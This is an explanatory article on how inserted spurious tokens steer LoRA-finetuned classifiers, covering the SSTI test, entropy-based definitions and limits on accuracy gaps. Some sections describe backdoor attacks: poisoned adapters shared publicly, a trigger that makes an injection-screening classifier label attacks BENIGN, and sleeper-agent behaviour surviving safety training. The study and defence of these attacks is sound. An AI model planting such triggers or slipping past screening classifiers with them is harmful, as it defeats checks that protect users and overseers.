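# Spurious tokens in finetuned language models: how a few inserted words can steer LoRA adapters

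## Low-rank finetuning and how shortcuts enter it

A language model finetuned to label film reviews as positive or negative can learn to give the same label to nearly every review that contains a date, whatever the reviewer thought of the film. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) produced this behaviour by adding one date to the training reviews of a single class. The date is a spurious token because it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. They finetuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method that takes less compute than full finetuning.

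### From pretraining to a classifier

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that multiply them by large matrices of weights. Pretraining sets the weights using a very large body of general text. Usually, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Finetuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task.

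In a classification task, each example is a text with a label from a short list. Developers often add a small layer that turns the model's final vector into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. They can also train the model to write the label as a word. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a classifier this way to answer INJECTION or BENIGN, depending on whether a user's prompt contains an attack on the system that receives it. Mateos Salles and colleagues chose classification because the possible answers form a small fixed set, whereas in free text every token in the vocabulary is a possible answer and relevant cues are harder to distinguish from irrelevant ones.

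Full finetuning can change all the pretrained weights. It turns the original weights Φ₀ into Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated that a hundred finetuned versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up about 35 TB at 350 GB each. Parameter-efficient finetuning (PEFT) avoids storing a full copy for each version by training only a small set of added or selected weights. LoRA is the best-known PEFT method.

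### The LoRA update

Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. It turns an input vector x of length k into an output W₀x of length d. Full finetuning would learn a change to this matrix with d × k separate entries. LoRA instead writes the change as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns.

The rank r is far smaller than d or k. Training freezes W₀ and adjusts only A and B, which together make up the adapter for that matrix.

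The layer's output becomes W₀x + BAx. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B builds a correction to the output from those numbers. At rank 1, the correction depends on a single number computed from the input and always lies along the same line in the output space. Each further unit of rank adds one independent direction. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and finetuning begins from exactly the pretrained model. They also multiply the correction by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes.

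Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a low rank can suffice if the change a task requires is itself simple. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 when they trained 0.3 million weights with LoRA, against 86.4 for full finetuning of all 125 million. Applying LoRA to every weight matrix and raising r towards the full rank of W₀ roughly recovers the expressive power of full finetuning.

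The saving is easy to count. B holds d × r weights and A holds r × k, so the adapter for one matrix has r(d + k). For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, a common size in models with about seven billion weights, the figures are:

| Method | Trained weights | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

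Developers usually adapt many matrices at once. *CrossVLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, adapts 128 matrices at rank 32 in a model of this width, for a total of 33.55 million trained weights, or 0.44% of the model.

In *DoRA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced a LoRA variant of the same name that splits each column of the weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction. Training adjusts the magnitude directly and the direction through a LoRA product: W = m(W₀ + BA)/‖W₀ + BA‖, where m holds one magnitude per column and the division scales every column to length one. Liu and colleagues wanted DoRA to behave more like full finetuning. They had observed that full finetuning could change magnitude a lot and direction only a little, or the reverse, while LoRA tended to change both in proportion.

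### Why training takes up a shortcut

Finetuning lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For classification, the usual loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each trained weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation doesn't consider whether an input is relevant to the task, so the model comes to rely on a date or a word of praise to the extent that doing so lowers the loss.

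A simple classifier shows how this happens. Suppose each word has one weight, a review's score is the sum of its words' weights, and a standard function turns the score into a probability p that the review is positive. Let y be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight of any word in the review is then p − y. If dates occur only in positive reviews, this gradient is negative whenever a date appears, so each of those training steps raises the date's weight. The word "slow" appears in both kinds of review, so some steps raise its weight and others lower it. Once the date's weight is large, p is close to 1 on every dated review and the gradient there is close to zero, so those reviews barely change the weights of the words that express an opinion.

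A language model combines its inputs in far more complicated ways, but the same kind of calculation drives its training. Under LoRA, the gradients change only A and B. The rank limits the number of independent directions in the update but not what they respond to, so even a rank-1 adapter can represent a correction that depends on a date. The algebra does not determine whether a lower rank makes the adapter more likely to learn such a correction.

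Models also tend to learn shortcuts early in training. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), describes how standard training favours simple features, which models pick up before more complex ones. Reading-comprehension models, for example, learned a shortcut within the first few training iterations, and this affected what they learned afterwards. Ordinary testing seldom exposes shortcuts because developers usually take the test set from the same dataset as the training data, so a shortcut that works on one also works on the other.

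### Accidental and planted shortcuts

Shortcuts can enter a dataset by accident. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis that extends the work on inserted dates, points out that datasets gathered from the web often contain leftover HTML and inconsistent formatting. Suppose a company collects complaints through an old web form that leaves a line-break tag in the text, and praise through a newer form that leaves none. The tag then separates the two classes perfectly, and a model can reach a low loss without learning anything about complaints. Prompt templates and metadata, such as a date stamp that only one source adds, can have the same effect. The experiments with dates insert the tokens on purpose, so they measure what happens when such residue correlates with a label, but not how often it does in ordinary datasets.

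An attacker can create the same pattern deliberately by choosing a trigger, which is a token or phrase, and pairing it with a chosen output in the training examples. The result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears when the trigger is present but not on ordinary inputs. One way to plant a backdoor is to add poisoned examples to a dataset that other people will train on.

Another way is to train a poisoned adapter and publish it. In Lelle's version of this attack, the adapter's producer controls the training data and procedure, and can test the result before release. The producer cannot alter the base model, whose published weights anyone can verify. The user receives the adapter's weights but not its training data. Lelle's example is a developer who downloads a classifier to screen incoming prompts for attacks. Anyone who knows the trigger can put it in front of a malicious prompt, and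 the classifier will label the prompt BENIGN.

Mateos Salles notes in the thesis that the mechanism is much the same whether the spurious tokens are accidental or planted, and the SSTI test (Seamless Spurious Token Injection) uses inserted tokens to study both cases. An attacker has a reason to keep the adapter accurate on ordinary inputs, since few people would use a poor one. No one designs stray markup in a dataset to preserve that accuracy, and a model trained on it may do badly whenever the markup is missing.

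### Earlier work on shortcuts and backdoors

Research on shortcuts in text classifiers predates LoRA. Much of it concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the examples, and their writing habits created patterns in the data. Second sentences that followed from the first tended to be shorter than neutral ones, and models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation such as "never" or "no" appeared. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set, HANS, to expose such rules, including the rule that one sentence follows from another if they share many words. Du and colleagues report that BERT-base, then a widely used model, lost more than 20% of its accuracy on language-understanding tasks when the test data came from a different distribution than the training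 data. Researchers usually finetuned every weight of such models, so full finetuning does not by itself prevent shortcuts.

Lelle traces backdoor research to BadNets, a 2017 study in which Gu and colleagues made small changes to the training data of image classifiers. The classifiers mislabelled any image that carried a trigger but kept their accuracy on the rest. By 2019, other researchers had applied the method to text. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained large language models to behave differently when a trigger was present, and found that the behaviour could survive safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

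The adapter itself became a target in the same year. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, imagined a medical adapter that answers health questions well but recommends one drug company whenever a certain symptom comes up. They then planted backdoors in coding and mathematics adapters, which remained useful for those tasks.

### How people share and merge adapters

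LoRA adapters are easy to share because they are small. For Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues put the adapter at about 10 MB and the full model at 14 GB. Most sharing happens on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models by the end of 2025, including over 113,000 adapters and other derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters on the site at hundreds of thousands.

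A user can merge an adapter into its base model by computing W₀ + BA once and storing the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) contrasts this advantage with methods that add extra tokens to every input. Companies that serve many customers often keep the adapters separate. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), a typical system holds thousands of them in memory and applies the right one to each request. Users also combine adapters, most simply by adding their updates to the base weights, W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. A shortcut that either adapter learned can then enter the combined model.

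Users often know little about the adapters they download. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew random samples of 40 public adapters per model family from search results. Of those that loaded, 66% targeted a different base model than the one the audit specified. This figure measures the risk of careless reuse. The share of broken adapters is lower, because many of the mismatched ones would work on their own base model. Such an audit can catch a mismatched base model or an update close to zero, but it would pass a working adapter that had learned to base its output on a date in the input.

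*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) mapped 63,000 models on Hugging Face and found that derivatives of newer generative models such as Llama 3 were overwhelmingly adapters, while classifiers almost always came from full finetuning. Most SSTI experiments apply LoRA to classifiers, a combination that was rare among shared models at the time. Their results extend to the typical public adapter only if similar shortcuts also form in models that generate text.

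## What makes a token spurious

Whether a token is a leftover HTML tag or an attacker's trigger, nearly all the texts that contain it have the same label. Mateos Salles and colleagues base their definition of a spurious token on this pattern. They use entropy to measure how uncertain the label remains given that the text contains the token.

### Measuring uncertainty about the label

Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits. If each label y has probability p(y), the entropy is

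H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over all the labels. Two equally likely labels give 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If 90% of texts are positive, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if all of them are positive it is zero. Five equally likely answers give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

The conditional entropy H(y | t) is the same quantity, computed only on the texts that contain the token t. Mateos Salles and colleagues define a set S of tokens as spurious for a label if

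H(y | s) ≪ H(y | t) for every token s in S and every token t outside S.

The sign ≪ means "much less than", without a numerical threshold. Most tokens had high entropy in the unmodified datasets tested, which included IMDB, a collection of film reviews with two labels, and CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five possible answers. A token with entropy close to zero is therefore unusual.

Suppose a training set holds 25,000 reviews, half of them positive, and someone adds a token to half of the positive ones. All 6,250 reviews with the token are positive, so the entropy of the label given the token, H(y | t), is 0 bits. Of the 18,750 reviews without the token, 6,250, or 1/3, are positive, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. The average entropy over the whole set is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.69 bits. Without knowing whether a review contains the token, the entropy of its label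 is 1 bit, so knowing this reduces the entropy by about 0.31 bits on average.

Part of that information comes from the unmodified reviews. The absence of the token is now evidence for "negative", because it lowers the chance that a review is positive from 1/2 to 1/3. Half of the new reviews are still positive even though none contain the token, so a classifier that has learned to lean towards "negative" when the token is absent will get some of them wrong.

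The effect grows with the number of reviews that carry the token:

| Positive reviews with the token | H(y given the token) | Chance that a review without it is positive | Information carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 review | 0 bits | 50.0% | 0.00004 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits | 42.9% | 0.14 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 33.3% | 0.31 bits |
| 75% | 0 bits | 20.0% | 0.55 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0% | 1 bit |

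H(y | t) is zero in every row. It measures how reliably a token predicts the label where the token occurs, but not how much of the dataset the token could help classify.

### Cases that entropy misjudges

Some IMDB reviewers include a rating such as "8/10" in their review. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), IMDB reviews are labeled positive if the reviewer's score is 7 or more out of 10, and negative if it is 4 or less. A written rating is therefore nearly enough to predict the label. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova found such ratings in at least 12% of IMDB reviews (*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, 2022).

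Classifiers use the ratings written in reviews. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, finetuned BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and edited the ratings in 100 test reviews. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions, and reversing it, so that a 1 became a 9, flipped 34%. They treat the rating as an artifact only because they define the task as inferring sentiment from prose that doesn't state the label. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, removed explicit ratings from their reviews before running their experiments. For a company that wants to know what customers thought, however, "8/10" is some of the best evidence in the text. The entropy is the same in both cases, and only the classifier's purpose differs.

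Ratings also show that the unit of measurement matters, because a rating as a whole has low entropy even where its parts do not. BERT's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits both "2/10" and "10/10" into three pieces, according to *Classifier Language Models* (2025), and the two ratings share the pieces "/" and "10". Ebert and colleagues point out that the token "3" occurs in positive and negative reviews alike, so a standard measure of association between single words and labels did not highlight it.

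Rare words cause the opposite error. A surname that occurs in only one review has an entropy of zero. A word unrelated to sentiment that occurs in five reviews has a 1 in 16 chance, or 2 × (1/2)⁵, of appearing with the same label every time. Among 10,000 such words, about 625 would look perfectly predictive by chance. Read literally, the definition puts all of them in S, since it compares S with every token outside it. Mateos Salles and colleagues left out tokens that occur in fewer than 50 samples when they charted the entropies. This cutoff removes nearly all of these coincidences, but it is not part of the definition.

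A frequency cutoff can also hide a real shortcut. Some experiments in the thesis by Mateos Salles inserted a single repeated date into reviews, and others drew the dates from pools of 50 or 100. The models relied on the dates in each case. If each of the 6,250 reviews had its own date, each date would carry 0.00004 bits and fall below any sensible cutoff, while the feature "contains a date" would still carry 0.31 bits. Mateos Salles and colleagues note that their definition extends to sequences of tokens, but "any date" is a category of strings, and someone has to think of that category before measuring its entropy.

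When texts contain negation, a word can matter a lot and still have maximum entropy. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a toy dataset of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so each has an H(y | t) of 1 bit. But replacing "not" with "very" always reverses the label. Each pair of words here has zero entropy, and the pairs are what a classifier should learn.

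An inserted date, a written rating, a surname that occurs once and the phrase "not good" all have low entropy.

### Should a single word ever predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which all labels are equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, this means p(y | t) = 0.5 for every word t, so the entropy of the label given any one word is 1 bit.

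Their example is the word "amazing". Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, knowing that it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They attribute the correlation to how often people choose the word in film reviews. They accept that a developer who only wants accurate predictions has good reason to use the correlation, but they object to treating the resulting accuracy as evidence that a machine understands how people express sentiment.

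They also explain why such correlations are hard to avoid. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but a collector discards a share r of the negative reviews that contain it. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share of reviews containing "amazing" becomes 1/(2 − r). If the collector discards half, this share rises from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it at 67% and makes the deviation from 50% easier to detect.

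Gardner and colleagues detect it with a z-statistic,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. Unlike entropy, z takes frequency into account. A word that occurs in five reviews, all positive, gets a z of 2.2. The token in the 6,250 reviews gets 79. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words and the strict correction they use for testing so many at once, the threshold is about 5. A word that occurs in 6,250 reviews, 54% of them positive, scores 6.3 and fails the test, although its entropy is 0.995 bits. The competency standard thus condemns many words that the SSTI definition would never single out.

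These mild correlations seem to affect models. For each label in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word on its own to a finetuned model. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words than with the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

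Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that requiring every word to be uninformative about the label treats different kinds of correlation alike. Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews because the reviewers like pizza. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group for whom "amazing" is an insult. Changing the noun in "the pizza was amazing" also usually preserves the sentiment, while changing the adjective often reverses it. Eisenstein then applies the requirement to a miniature language where every sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated and an adjective. All the words are uninformative only if no subject is better liked than another and exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones are negated. Real text will almost never meet these conditions.

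Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that context can reverse the meaning of a word, and argue that it can also reverse the meaning of a phrase. A dataset balanced word by word therefore still leaves two-word shortcuts like those in their toy example, and balancing word pairs still leaves three-word shortcuts. A dataset balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text contains nothing to learn. They add that many correlations are useful defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume that they are.

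Gardner and colleagues themselves note an exception. When a test asks whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, the pair "have" and "of" almost determines the answer, but they don't count it as an artifact because English grammar produces it. Competency works best as a demanding standard for test sets, but it is too broad to define a spurious token because it puts "amazing" in the same class as a stray date.

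### Relevance as a question about cause

The date is spurious because changing it should not change the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the correct label, in texts that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces the label, in texts that have neither.

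For a date in a film review, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both zero. Negation, by contrast, can be necessary. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that a price difference "compounds to a hefty sum over time", but it wouldn't without the word "not". Adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence seldom creates a contradiction, though, so the word is far from sufficient. Joshi and colleagues call both kinds of feature spurious because neither is sufficient, but they stress that a good model should ignore features like the date and must use features like negation. When they removed negation from a model's internal representation, the model's performance fell significantly.

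Their example of an irrelevant feature closely resembles SSTI. They added "!!" to the end of the second sentence in 25% of the examples in a natural language inference dataset, and 90% of those had the label "neutral". If the other two labels share the remainder equally, the label's entropy given "!!" is 0.57 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally likely labels, so a wholly irrelevant token need not be a perfect predictor.

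A causal test still depends on what produces the label. If annotators judge the review from its text, changing "8/10" to "2/10" may well change their verdict. If the label is the score the reviewer entered on the website, editing the text afterwards doesn't change it, because the reviewer's opinion caused both the written rating and the stored score. Eisenstein raises the same problem of causal direction and concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. Invariance tests check whether predictions stay the same when a property changes, and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise describes them as depending on an analyst's belief that the property is irrelevant.

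Mateos Salles and colleagues acknowledge that some associations between tokens and labels are meaningful, and they restrict their study to irrelevant ones. Their working definition requires both low entropy and irrelevance, but the formula covers only low entropy. In their experiments, they know the tokens are irrelevant because they choose and insert them. In a dataset gathered from the web, scanning for low entropy can only produce a list of candidates, and a person has to judge which are irrelevant.

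### Correct labels, changed labels and strings found by search

A token can come to control a classifier in different ways. SSTI adds tokens to examples of one class and leaves the labels correct. Every dated review in the example above really is positive, so the date and the reviewer's words both indicate the same label.

In the most common form of backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to training examples and changes their labels. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an attacker who adds the meaningless word "mb" to comments such as "this movie is tasteful" and labels them negative. In their experiments, they poisoned 20% of the training set. They treat the trigger as a spurious correlation and search for it with the z-statistic, although some harmless words also get extreme scores.

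Both methods can bring H(y | t) close to zero, but only relabelling directly trains the model to let the trigger override the text. To fit a relabelled review, a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word must give "mb" enough weight to outweigh all the praise around it. With correct labels, the date never conflicts with the reviewer's opinion in training. If the model already reads a review as clearly positive, learning the date does little to reduce the loss. A model that still calls a hostile review positive because of a date has extended the shortcut to a kind of conflict that was absent from its training. Success with correctly labelled examples is therefore more surprising, and a failure there would not show that the model could resist relabelled ones.

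Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) demonstrate both methods on images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto correctly labelled training pictures of cats, which made the classifier more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures. In another experiment, they put a small red square on 1% of the training images and changed their labels to one class. They argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a feature already in the data.

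An attacker can also leave the training data alone and search a finished model for an input string that pushes its predictions towards one label. Such a string is often called a universal trigger, though nobody planted it. It may exploit an accidental shortcut. For example, several words that Wallace and colleagues identified in their 2019 work on universal triggers also stand out in Gardner and colleagues' analysis of SNLI. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a counterpart in images, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball" because of how that class looks in the original training data. Removing inserted tokens from a dataset doesn't protect against these attacks, because the attacker hasn't inserted any.

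Mateos Salles describes SSTI in the thesis as a tool for studying how LoRA finetuning interacts with spurious correlations, and "not a backdoor attack". This distinction is about purpose, since the earlier paper by Mateos Salles and colleagues uses the term "SSTI attacks". SSTI also differs technically from a backdoor attack as Khaddaj and colleagues define it. They require that the trigger works and that performance on ordinary inputs stays about the same, but SSTI does not require performance on ordinary inputs to be preserved.

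## The injection test and what its scores measure

SSTI tests each model twice, once on unmodified test data and once on test data that contains the inserted tokens. Most of the published results are differences between these two scores. A difference of only one percentage point can come from a classifier that follows the token every time, and on a dataset with 28 classes no classifier can produce a much larger difference.

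### From a clean dataset to two test scores

The test has five steps:

1. Choose one class of a labelled dataset, such as the positive reviews in IMDB.
2. Choose a share p of that class's examples. Mateos Salles and colleagues used 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
3. Insert tokens into those examples and leave the labels alone. The dose is one token, 5% of the text's length or 10% of it. The tokens go at the start, at the end or in random places.
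4. Finetune a model on the resulting dataset.
5. Test the model on the clean test set, then on a copy injected with the same settings.

"Light" and "aggressive" describe only how many tokens are injected into each affected example. Light injection can still affect every example of the class, as it did in the experiment that gave the strongest evidence of control by a single token.

The inserted tokens are dates between 1900 and 2100, country names from a list of more than 190, or HTML tags from a list of more than 100. In the basic setup, the program draws a new item for each insertion, so an aggressively injected review contains many different dates.

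The code in Mateos Salles's thesis gives the exact dose. It splits the text at spaces, takes 5% or 10% of the word count, rounds down and inserts that many items, with a minimum of one. A 200-word review therefore gets 10 or 20 dates, and a 23-word sentence from a financial report gets one or two. Light and aggressive injection are the same for texts shorter than 20 words, which get one item at either setting. Comparisons between the doses are therefore most informative on long texts such as film reviews.

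A "token" in SSTI is a string between two spaces, which a model's tokenizer may split into several pieces. Most HTML tags come in pairs, so inserting a pair "at the start" means putting the opening tag first and the closing tag somewhere later in the text. Inserting a pair "at the end" means putting the closing tag last and the opening tag somewhere before it.

Anyone who repeats the experiments should also check how their version of the code defines the dose setting. In an example accompanying the paper by Mateos Salles and colleagues, a setting of 1 adds one date to a four-word sentence. In the thesis code, 1 means 100% of the text's length, so it would add four dates to the same sentence.

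### Datasets, models and training settings

The main experiments use four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Financial Classification | Sentiment of a financial statement | 3 | 4,550 | 506 |
| CommonSenseQA | Correct answer to a multiple-choice question | 5 | 9,740 | 1,220 |
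| Bias in Bios | Occupation of the person in a short biography | 28 | 257,000 | 99,100 |

In CommonSenseQA, the class is the position of the correct answer among the five options. A token might therefore mark questions whose first option is correct, a property unrelated to their subject.

The models range from 22 million to 8 billion weights, apart from one extra run on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion. The smallest is Snowflake's arctic-embed-xs, which turns texts into vectors for search. Snowflake's larger arctic-embed-l has 335 million weights. The others are Apple's OpenELM, with 270 million and 3 billion, and Meta's Llama 3, with 3 billion and 8 billion.

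Mateos Salles and colleagues finetuned each model with LoRA at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64. For models with fewer than a billion weights, they used batches of 16 examples per GPU, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 10⁻⁵ and 500 training steps. For larger models, they used batches of 2 to 14, depending on memory and dataset size.

Five hundred steps is a short training run. At 16 examples per step, one GPU would see 8,000 examples, about a third of the IMDB training set, and all eight available GPUs together would go through the set about two and a half times. The paper describes the models as trained until convergence, but for arctic-embed-xs at rank 1, extending training from 500 to 5,000 steps reduced the accuracy gap on IMDB from 20.14 to 6.95 points, so at least for this model, the 500-step result reflects an early stage of training.

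### The accuracy gap and clean recall

Both test scores are balanced accuracies, meaning the model's recall averaged over all classes. Recall is the share of a class's examples that the model identifies correctly. Each class counts equally in the average, however many examples it has.

The accuracy gap is the balanced accuracy on the injected test set minus that on the clean one. On their project page, Mateos Salles and colleagues call this "accuracy degradation", although a positive value means the model did better with the tokens present. The name makes sense if a developer tests the model on inputs with the tokens and users later give it inputs without them.

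The gap is the difference between one model's scores on two test sets. It doesn't show how much finetuning on injected data lowered accuracy, because measuring that requires a comparison with the clean score of a model finetuned on clean data (the 0% setting).

Clean recall, written r, is the share of the chosen class that the model identifies when no token is present. Suppose a classifier identifies 80% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones, for a balanced accuracy of 85%. If we insert a date into half of the positive reviews and the classifier labels every dated review positive, recall is 100% on the dated half and still 80% on the other half, so recall for the class rises to 90%. Balanced accuracy also rises to 90%. The accuracy gap is only 5 points, even though the date determines the label every time it appears.

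### The largest possible gap

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any dataset. Let K be the number of classes. The injected test set differs from the clean one only in a share p of one class, so only one of the K recalls can change. In that class, the share 1 − p without the token keeps its recall of r. The token can raise recall on the remaining share p from r to 1 at most. Recall for the whole class is then at most (1 − p)r + p, an increase of p(1 − r), and averaging over K classes divides this by K:

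accuracy gap ≤ p(1 − r)/K.

This ceiling is calculated from the published definitions and assumes that the examples with the token are a random sample of their class. A single result can be slightly above it if those examples happen to be harder than the rest.

Most of the published tables use p = 0.5. The next table compares the ceilings at that share with the largest gaps that Mateos Salles and colleagues report for LoRA and its variant DoRA. Rearranging the formula gives r ≤ 1 − K × gap/p, so each gap also implies an upper bound on the model's clean recall.

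| Dataset | Ceiling if r = 0 | Ceiling if r = 0.9 | Largest reported gap | Clean recall implied by that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25 points | 2.5 points | 20.14 points | at most 19% |
| Financial Classification | 16.7 points | 1.7 points | 7.50 points | at most 55% |
| CommonSenseQA | 10 points | 1 point | 10.04 points | about 0% |
| Bias in Bios | 1.8 points | 0.18 points | 1.06 points | at most 41% |

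On CommonSenseQA, the value 10.04 appears for eleven combinations of model, method, rank and dose. The ceiling explains this repetition; nothing about the models would. The test set has about 244 questions per class. If a class has 243 and the token is inserted into 122 of them, p is slightly above one half and the ceiling is 10.04 points. The value 9.96, which appears four times, results if the token changes one fewer answer.

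A model reaches the ceiling only if it answers every question correctly with the token and incorrectly without it. These questions are a random half of the class, so the model is very unlikely to have recognized more than a few percent of the other half.

A classifier can do this without learning anything about the questions. As with the marked IMDB reviews, the absence of the token counts against the marked class, which makes up only 11.1% of the training questions without the token, compared with 22.2% for each of the other classes. A classifier that knows nothing else should therefore never choose the marked class when the token is absent, so its clean recall is zero. If it always chooses that class when the token is present, the gap is 10 points. A gap at the ceiling can mean that the task was too hard for the model and it learned only the token.

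A small gap is just as ambiguous. Llama 3 with 3 billion weights had the same gap, 1.06 points, on IMDB at rank 32 and on Bias in Bios at rank 1, both under aggressive injection. That is 4% of the largest possible gap on IMDB but 59% on Bias in Bios, a difference that comparing raw gaps hides. The IMDB result is compatible with a clean recall of up to 96%, while on Bias in Bios the model must have missed at least 59% of the chosen occupation's biographies when the token was absent.

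The IMDB result doesn't show that the model is robust to the token either. At p = 0.5, a classifier with a clean recall of 96% can have a gap of at most 1 point, even if it gives the token's label to every review with a date. This is because the matched test inserts dates only into positive reviews, and the classifier already labels nearly all of those correctly. Low gaps for large models on easy tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether a date could override a reviewer's opinion.

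### Checking the ceiling against code and images

The released code supports the formula's main assumptions. The program that Mateos Salles printed changes only the text of examples with the chosen label, and never the label itself. If the test set goes through the same program, the inserted tokens therefore affect recall for that class only.

The code's documentation defines p as the share of examples with the chosen label that get the token. But when the size of the dataset is known, the code draws a share p of the whole dataset at random and inserts the token only into the drawn examples that have the chosen label. The share within the class is therefore p on average but varies from draw to draw. For a class of about 244 test questions and p = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 7 questions, which moves the ceiling on CommonSenseQA by about 0.6 points. Because the random seed is fixed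 by default, the same questions would get the token in every run, and the ceiling would be the same across models. Mateos Salles and colleagues describe the toolkit released with the earlier paper as sampling within the chosen label. A maximum of 10.04 is consistent with both sampling methods.

As another check in the thesis, Mateos Salles finetuned the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. A coloured patch replaced the token. When m classes each have their own patch, the changes in their recalls add up, so with zero clean recall the ceiling is mp/K. For p = 1, the ceiling is 10 points with one marked class and 50 with five, and the LoRA results were 9.9 to 10.0 and 49.9 to 50.0. At p = 1, the absence of a patch rules out every marked class, which would explain a clean recall of zero.

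The ceiling also changes how to interpret the thesis's conclusion that marking more classes amplifies reliance on the shortcut. At p = 0.75, the gap was 0.3 to 0.4 points with one marked class, 2.6 to 3.3 with five and 2.9 to 4.0 with ten. Dividing by the number of marked classes gives 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 points per class. Much of the increase in the total gap comes from summing over more classes, and the gap per class doesn't rise steadily.

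### Testing whether the token overrides the text

In the matched test, as in training, the token never conflicts with the text, so the classifier could use either to answer correctly. Adding the token to examples of another class makes them conflict and shows which one the classifier follows.

In one experiment, Mateos Salles and colleagues added a date to every IMDB test review, whatever its class. A model trained on data in which dates marked class 0 assigned only 314 of the 25,000 reviews to class 1. Half of the reviews belong to class 1, so the model must have misclassified at least 97% of those, which an accuracy gap could not have shown.

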